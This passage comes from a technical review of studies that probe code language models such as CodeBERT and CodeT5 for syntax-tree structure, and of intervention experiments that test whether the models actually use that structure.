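| CodeRL | 13 | 0.64 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen 3.7B | 11 | 0.57 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
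| CodeT5+ 2B | 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

For identifiers, every model is less accurate at 6 edges than at 2. With CodeT5+ 220M, for example, accuracy falls steadily from 0.82 to 0.52. Anand and colleagues argue that models with such gaps can't work out how a program will run.

Identifiers are not harder than other tokens for every model, however. CodeT5+ 220M and CodeGen do slightly better on them.

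The models do much better on a simpler task, deciding whether a keyword and another token are siblings. Using GraphCodeBERT's last layer, DirectProbe correctly identifies 87 per cent of siblings and 76 per cent of non-siblings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The states therefore contain useful information about which tokens belong together, even if exact distances are hard to recover.

Using the last layer also makes the models look worse. For keywords and identifiers, CodeBERT's average accuracy is 0.70 at layer 5 and 0.62 at layer 12, the last layer. GraphCodeBERT's is 0.67 and 0.61 at the same layers. The distance probe also does best at layer 5.

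DirectProbe has no weights to train, but it learns from labelled examples. If `def` and the colon after it are always 2 edges apart, a new pair will fall near the old ones and get the right label, even if the states do little more than identify the two tokens. Anand and colleagues report no results for static embeddings or untrained models, so their study can't separate the effects of vocabulary and syntax either.

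### Fine-tuned and larger models

Anand and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning and greater size make models encode syntax worse. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Training CodeT5 to summarise code lowered its average accuracy on identifiers from 0.61 to 0.53 at the last layer. CodeRL is a larger CodeT5 trained to generate code using the results of test cases as feedback. Its accuracy is 0.57, compared with 0.59 for the model it started from, so this training seems to have changed little. With about 1,300 test pairs, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

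The pattern with size is clearer within the CodeT5+ family, where accuracy on identifiers falls from 0.67 to 0.63 to 0.55 as models grow. But the 2B model differs in design as well as size, with an encoder and decoder modelled on CodeGen.

DirectProbe may also put larger models at a disadvantage. It uses whole hidden states, and larger hidden states have room for more information unrelated to syntax. A trained projection could discard that information.

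### Attention thresholds

Anand and colleagues also re-examine Wan and colleagues' finding that attention in deep layers matches the syntax tree. Only 0.14 per cent of CodeBERT's attention weights are above Wan and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, so these weights cover very few of the relations in the tree.

Anand and colleagues measured how well each head matched the tree by balancing precision and recall, and most heads did best with a threshold of 0.05. They then used the same measure to choose the best head in each layer. In CodeBERT and similar models, these heads covered a smaller share of syntactic relations in the deeper layers, which contradicts Wan and colleagues' conclusion that the last two layers are best. Encoder-decoder models did not show this decline.

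The criticism of the threshold is convincing. Anand and colleagues also argue that the heads with the highest precision mostly attend to the next token, but this matters less for Wan and colleagues' figures, which exclude adjacent tokens.

Anand and colleagues tested whether attention omits relations that involve identifiers by counting the changes needed to turn the attention links into the syntactic ones. Adding these relations raised the number of changes per token by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so the attention links probably include few of them. But each comparison uses a single head, and the 12 heads in a CodeBERT layer could cover different relations. The best head's recall of at most 40 per cent is therefore a lower limit for the layer.

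### Linear and non-linear encodings

The most serious claim against the linear probes is that models encode syntax non-linearly, which Anand and colleagues infer from the number of clusters. If each distance label had one cluster, flat boundaries could separate any two labels, and they would call the encoding linear. They report usually finding about twice as many clusters as labels, and conclude that a simple probe is not enough to study these models.

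However, DirectProbe can need extra clusters even when the linear encoding of tree distance is perfect. Suppose the hidden states have two dimensions and squared distance equals path distance. Two pairs of tokens 4 edges apart could have differences (2, 0) and (0, 2), since both have squared length 4. A pair 2 edges apart could have difference (1, 1), with squared length 2. This point lies halfway between the other two, so any cluster containing both would also cover it. DirectProbe therefore needs three clusters for two labels, while a structural probe recovers every distance without error.

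The two methods define linearity differently. The structural probe maps hidden states linearly to a new space, but its predicted distance is the squared length of the difference between two mapped states. Differences for pairs at the same distance lie on a sphere around the origin, with smaller distances on spheres inside it. No flat boundary can separate one full sphere from another inside it. We would therefore expect extra clusters if the structural probe's account were right, so they are not evidence against it.

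The cluster counts are also less uniform than claimed. For keywords and any token, every result has at least 9 clusters for the 5 distances. But for keywords and identifiers, Anand and colleagues report 32 combinations of model and layer, and half have exactly 5 clusters. These include layer 5 of CodeBERT and of GraphCodeBERT, which would count as linear by their own test, although the clusters almost touch.

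The size of the hidden states could explain much of this pattern. All 12 results from models with 1,024 or more dimensions have exactly 5 clusters, compared with 4 of the 20 results from models with 768. More dimensions make it easier to separate any set of points. By a classical result, a flat boundary can separate two randomly labelled groups about half the time when the total number of points is

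$$N = 2(d+1),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is 2,050 points for 1,024 dimensions and 1,538 for 768. Two distances together have about 2,080 training pairs, so in the larger models even random labels would often be separable. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on the sample size.

Some of the extra clusters are also too small to be good evidence of a non-linear encoding. In a third task, which tests data flow with three labels, the last layers of CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and PLBART each have four clusters, but one cluster in each model contains only a single pair.

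The accuracies are also hard to compare with the linear probes' scores. AST-Probe ranks the gaps between adjacent tokens, and the distance probe ranks all pairs of tokens. DirectProbe must predict the exact distance between a keyword and another token, so predicting 5 edges instead of 6 counts as fully wrong, although it would hardly affect a ranking. An accuracy of 0.6 on exact distances is compatible with a rank correlation of 0.85.

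A direct way to test for non-linear encoding is to make the structural probe itself non-linear. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) keeps the matrix $B$ but replaces the dot product between mapped vectors with other functions, called kernels. With the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance becomes

$$d^2 = 2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. This always rises with the linear probe's distance and levels off at 2. For any given $B$, the two probes therefore rank all pairs in the same order and would get the same rank correlation. Only the training differs, because the Gaussian version stops distinguishing between pairs that are already far apart. If it did better on code, that would suggest that long distances distort the linear probe's training, and a linear subspace could still hold the tree.

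*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) simplifies this by applying the function to each token separately. Its Gaussian version reduces each token to a single number, so all the tokens lie on a line. Three points on a line can't all be equally far apart, as `selected`, `=` and `element` should be. A probe that is more flexible in one respect can thus fail to represent distances that the plain linear probe handles easily. A fair comparison on code would need the same number of dimensions and a control task for each probe.

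## Whether models use the tree that probes find

A model may not use a syntax tree to predict code, even if a probe can decode the tree from its hidden states. For example, if the `]` in `total(items[i])` is masked, the right answer depends only on which bracket was opened last. CodeBERT could therefore predict it by tracking open brackets, without representing the call or the subscript inside it. AST-Probe might still recover both nodes from the same hidden states.

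*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) distinguishes the features in a hidden state that a probe uses to predict the tree from those that the model's later layers use to produce the output. A high probe score is evidence only about the features the probe uses, and the two sets could overlap almost completely or not at all.

### Attention and task performance

One approach is to check whether models that follow the tree more closely also perform better. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CAT-probing*, did this for code summarisation, the task of writing an English description of a function. Write $A_{ij}$ for the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ and $D_{ij}$ for their distance in the tree. With a threshold for each, the CAT-score is

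$$\frac{\#\{A_{ij}>\theta_A \ \text{and}\ D_{ij}<\theta_D\}}{\#\{A_{ij}>\theta_A \ \text{or}\ D_{ij}<\theta_D\}},$$

where the counts cover all pairs of tokens in all programs. If 20 pairs have high attention, 30 are close in the tree and 10 are both, the score is 10/40 = 0.25.

Chen and colleagues used 3,000 functions in each of four languages and averaged the attention of the last layer's 12 heads. They left out token types that receive little attention. GraphCodeBERT had the highest CAT-score, followed by CodeBERT and then RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues report "strong concordance" between the CAT-scores and the models' summarisation scores. A fourth model, UniXcoder, did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to its mixed training.

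This is weak evidence, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Repeating the test in four languages adds little because the models are the same. GraphCodeBERT also builds on CodeBERT, which builds on RoBERTa, so anything that increases with training on code would produce this order.

The distances are also a problem because Chen and colleagues added an edge between every pair of adjacent tokens. In the running example, this cuts the distance from `element` to `break` from 5 to 1. Adjacent tokens therefore always count as close, so attention to the next token raises the score whatever the tree's structure.

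Hernández López and colleagues left the corresponding question about AST-Probe to future work. They noted only that GraphCodeBERT, which scores slightly higher than CodeBERT on their probe, also does better on several tasks, such as code search.

### Probe scores and grammar tests in English

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, ran a much larger comparison on English, with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability.

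They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and one that predicts which word governs each word. They then ran a regression across the models to see how well each probe's score on the acceptable sentences predicted BLiMP accuracy.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
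| Governing word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant, and the best probe explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement (choosing between words like "himself" and "herself") shows significant results, and only with the structural and orthogonal probes.

Even that result may be spurious. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict distances between static word vectors, which have nothing to do with sentence structure. The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.30.

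They also looked at single edges. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model has to link "aggravate" to "prints" to choose the plural verb. But in three of four difficult test sets, roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models were mismatches, where either the probe found the relevant edge and the model got the sentence pair wrong, or the probe missed the edge and the model got the pair right.

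This figure is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the edge in 90 per cent of sentences and the model gets half the pairs right, their results must differ at least 40 per cent of the time, even if the model is right only when the probe finds the edge. A better measure would be how much more often the model is right when the probe finds the edge than when it doesn't.

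Each model could still use its tree despite the weak correlation, since all 32 might encode enough syntax for these sentences and differ in accuracy for other reasons. But the weak correlation means we can't infer that a model with a higher probe score has a better command of grammar, and there is no obvious reason this inference would be safer for code.

### Predicting hidden states from syntax

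Another limitation of probes is that their scores don't measure how much of a hidden state syntax accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden states from known features, such as a word's identity and its place in the tree. They measure the share of variance that the regression fails to explain,

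$$\mathrm{UV} = 1-R^2,$$

then remove one group of features and refit. The rise in UV is what that group contributes beyond the others. This also separates syntax from vocabulary.

In BERT and speech models, removing either the syntactic or the lexical features raised UV, and removing the lexical ones raised it more. Shen, Bentum and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what vocabulary explains. However, their syntactic features include word position and sentence length, so some of the contribution may not be syntactic.

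Their speech results show that the property a probe decodes more accurately can contribute less to a model's hidden states. An ordinary probe of one speech model identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but speaker identity contributed less to the hidden states than speech sounds did.

One could apply the same method to CodeBERT by predicting its layer-5 states from token identity, position and AST features. This still wouldn't test whether the model uses these features, a limitation of the method that Shen, Bentum and colleagues acknowledge. Later layers can make no use of a feature that explains much of the variance in the layer-5 states, or depend heavily on one that explains little.

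### Training attention to follow the tree

If tree structure helps with a task, training a model to follow it more closely should improve performance. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Structure-aware Fine-tuning for Code Pre-trained Models*, tested this by adding a second term to the loss during fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} S\big(A_h,\ \mathrm{Linear}(D)\big).$$

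Here $A_h$ is the attention of head $h$ in the first layer, $D$ contains the path distances between tokens in the AST, and $S$ is the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A learned linear layer puts the distances on the same scale as the attention weights. The model needs the parser only during training.

The table shows scores without and with the extra loss. Summary scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, and translation scores are the percentage of translations that match the reference exactly.

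| Model | Summaries | Java to C# | C# to Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 15.08 → 16.41 | 56.1 → 59.3 | 57.9 → 61.0 |
| CodeBERT | 16.37 → 16.96 | 59.0 → 61.3 | 58.8 → 62.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 16.53 → 17.30 | 59.4 → 62.3 | 58.8 → 61.5 |
| CodeT5 | 18.25 → 18.45 | 65.9 → 67.5 | 66.9 → 67.7 |

CodeT5 gained least, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues attribute to the structure it had already learned from its identifier tasks. They also conclude that the method helps more when there is less training data. These are the gains for translation from Java to C#:

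| Training data | CodeBERT, BLEU | CodeBERT, exact match | CodeT5, BLEU | CodeT5, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.2 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 2.3 | 0.96 | 1.6 |

The BLEU gains shrink steadily as the data increases from 20 to 80 per cent, as the paper claims. But both models' exact-match gains are largest with the full data. Ordinary CodeBERT also scored higher on exact match with 80 per cent of the data (61.5) than with all of it (59.0), and slightly higher than CodeBERT with the extra loss and all the data (61.3). Either the scores vary by a couple of points between runs, or the full-data baselines were trained differently. Either way, gains of 2 or 3 points are less certain than they appear.

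Even a reliable gain would not show that the original model used the tree. The extra loss adds information from a parser and changes the weights, so the result is about a different model. If anything, a model that already made full use of the tree should gain little from the extra loss.

It is also unclear whether the tree itself caused the improvement. Attention to nearby tokens might help just as much, and almost any constraint on attention might reduce overfitting. Running the same training with distances between tokens in the text, or with distances from another program's tree, would test both explanations. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that CAT-scores rose in all three models they checked, so the extra loss probably did bring attention closer to the tree.

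### Changing the tree inside the model

A direct test is to change the tree information in the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. One way is to remove it. Since the rows of AST-Probe's matrix $B$ are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, subtracting

$$h_i' = h_i-B^{\top}Bh_i$$

leaves $Bh_i'$ close to zero for every token. The probe then predicts a distance of about zero at every gap, and the later layers have to work without the syntactic subspace. Tucker and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, amnesic probing, can reveal whether a model uses a feature but not how.

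They instead move the hidden states until the probe predicts a different tree. The probe's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes the states to reduce the probe's error on the new tree. For a linear distance probe, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = 2B^{\top}B(h_i-h_j),$$

so plain gradient descent changes only the part of the state that the probe reads. (Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately, so their changes could also spread to other directions.)

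They tested this on BERT with sentences that have two valid parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the boy and the dog form one phrase, the missing word should be plural, as in "were". If the dog starts a new clause, the word should be singular, as in "was". Moving the states towards the first parse should therefore make "were" more likely.

Altering BERT's embeddings with distance probes changed its predictions. The effect was strongest with a three-layer, non-linear probe, which significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers including 6 to 14. A second set of sentences gave similar results. Alterations made with the depth probe had no consistent effect, even though the probe predicted depth well. None of the probes had much effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, although they recovered its syntax accurately too.

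These two failures are the clearest evidence that a model may not use a tree even when a probe can decode it well. The successes are a bit harder to interpret because the method also changes the state of the masked word. By the middle layers, this state may already contain a guess at the missing word, so changing its distances to other words could change the guess directly, without the model using the tree.

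There is also evidence from left-to-right models. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict a parser's state partway through a sentence. They report that using these probes to change GPT-2's hidden states steers the model's behaviour.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that this probe assumes a mechanism the model is unlikely to have. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features that are each active only occasionally, and estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the output on ambiguous text. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was" if the bill is the subject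 of the next clause.

In the small model Pythia-70m, they found 65 influential features for this type of sentence and 155 for another. Many of the late-layer features were syntactic, such as one for the ends of subordinate clauses, while the early layers mostly had word detectors and heuristics. The features together did not closely reproduce the model's behaviour, so important parts of the mechanism are missing. But the result suggests that the model uses both syntax and shortcuts, and a good account of code models might need to include both.

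### A test for CodeBERT

An arXiv search for interventions on the hidden states of code models found none, though a single search could have missed some. The closest studies change the model's input or settings instead. *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?* (2024) compares masking particular AST node types in the input with masking random tokens. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023) estimates the effects of changing the test programs or settings such as the number of layers.

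A removal test would be fairly simple. AST-Probe scores highest on CodeBERT at layer 5, so a researcher could remove that layer's 128-dimensional subspace from every token's state. The later layers could not then get the removed information any other way.

The researcher would then mask closing brackets and keywords in new programs and measure the probability that CodeBERT assigns to the right token, with and without the removal. The best tokens to mask are those that can't be inferred from the neighbouring tokens, such as an `else` many lines after its `if`. Masked variable names would be a comparison, since removing syntax should affect their predictions less.

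Removing 128 of 768 dimensions may do damage whatever they contain, so the test needs a baseline of many random 128-dimensional subspaces. A random subspace contains on average a sixth of a vector's squared length, but the syntactic one may contain much more. The baseline should therefore include subspaces that remove about the same amount of variance. With cross-entropy as the loss, the effect to report is

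$$\text{loss without the syntactic subspace}-\text{loss without a random subspace}.$$

Suppose the correct bracket has a probability of 0.85 after a random subspace is removed and 0.45 after the syntactic subspace is removed. The losses are 0.16 and 0.80, so the effect is the difference, 0.64. If the effect is large for brackets and keywords but near zero for names, CodeBERT probably relies on something syntactic in the subspace, though it could be a count of open brackets rather than a tree.

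If removing the probe's subspace had no effect, CodeBERT might not use the tree, or it might hold the same information in the other 640 dimensions. Training a new AST-Probe on those remaining dimensions would help distinguish the two explanations. If the new probe still scored well, the removal would have left tree information behind.

One could test whether CodeBERT uses the tree itself by adapting Tucker and colleagues' method to `x = a + b * c` with the `*` masked. The tree depends on the missing operator, since `*` groups `b` with `c`, while `+` would group `a` with `b`. The researcher would move the visible tokens' states towards one of these trees without editing the masked token's state. If CodeBERT uses the tree, moving them towards the one that groups `b` with `c` should make `*` and `/` more likely, and moving them towards the other should favour `+` and `-`.
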